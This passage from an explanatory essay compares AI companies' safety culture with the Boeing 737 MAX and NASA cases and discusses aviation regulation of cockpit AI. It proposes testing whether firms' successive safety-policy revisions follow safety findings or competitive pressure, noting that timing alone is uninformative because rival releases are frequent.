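But the MAX weakens any broader claim that strict regulation and the fear of a costly failure will keep competition from harming safety, because Boeing was subject to both. The harm came through a familiar aircraft and a promise about training, and someone watching only for reckless use of new technology would have missed it. Companies may also have held back because the technology was immature, and if so, they could become less cautious as it improves.

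*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that developers of safety-critical AI for aircraft must still follow guidelines from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. It also predicts that a shortage of about 700,000 pilots by 2043 will bring more AI into the cockpit. Pressure on the guidelines will therefore probably grow. Hunt's finding is less reassuring for AI outside aviation, because much of the caution he described depended on companies needing a regulator's approval.

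### Greater awareness, and a test for slipping standards

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun" to show that AI companies are drifting towards disaster. The full evidence of such a drift appears only after the disaster. Resignations and weaker safety policies are consistent with their account, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also concede that they treat companies and governments much the same, although the two have different incentives.

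The difference most favourable to AI is that its developers know far more about the danger than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. AI safety is an established field, the main companies employ large safety teams, and some of them publicly describe the risks of their own products. This probably makes AI safer than the two cases suggest. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, though they admit that this is hard to verify. Events at Boeing give their view some support, since Curtis Ewbank and Edward Pierson both raised safety concerns there but lacked the authority to act on them.

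Their test of whether policy changes follow safety findings or competition could reveal slipping standards before a disaster. Researchers would compare successive versions of each company's safety policies and of the documents it publishes with its models. If standards are slipping, the language should become more permissive and clauses about matching competitors should become more entrenched. If companies are learning, they should refine or strengthen the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Researchers could also check the timeline of these changes against the accounts of former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike of OpenAI.

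Timing alone would be a poor guide, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals' major releases came at random, once every three weeks on average, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before any policy change would be:

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 0.76

About three-quarters of policy changes would follow a rival's release even if companies paid no attention to their rivals, so researchers would have to study what changed and what reasons the company gave. The public saw most of Boeing's internal records only after 346 people had died, but AI companies publish many of their policy documents, so researchers can at least start now.
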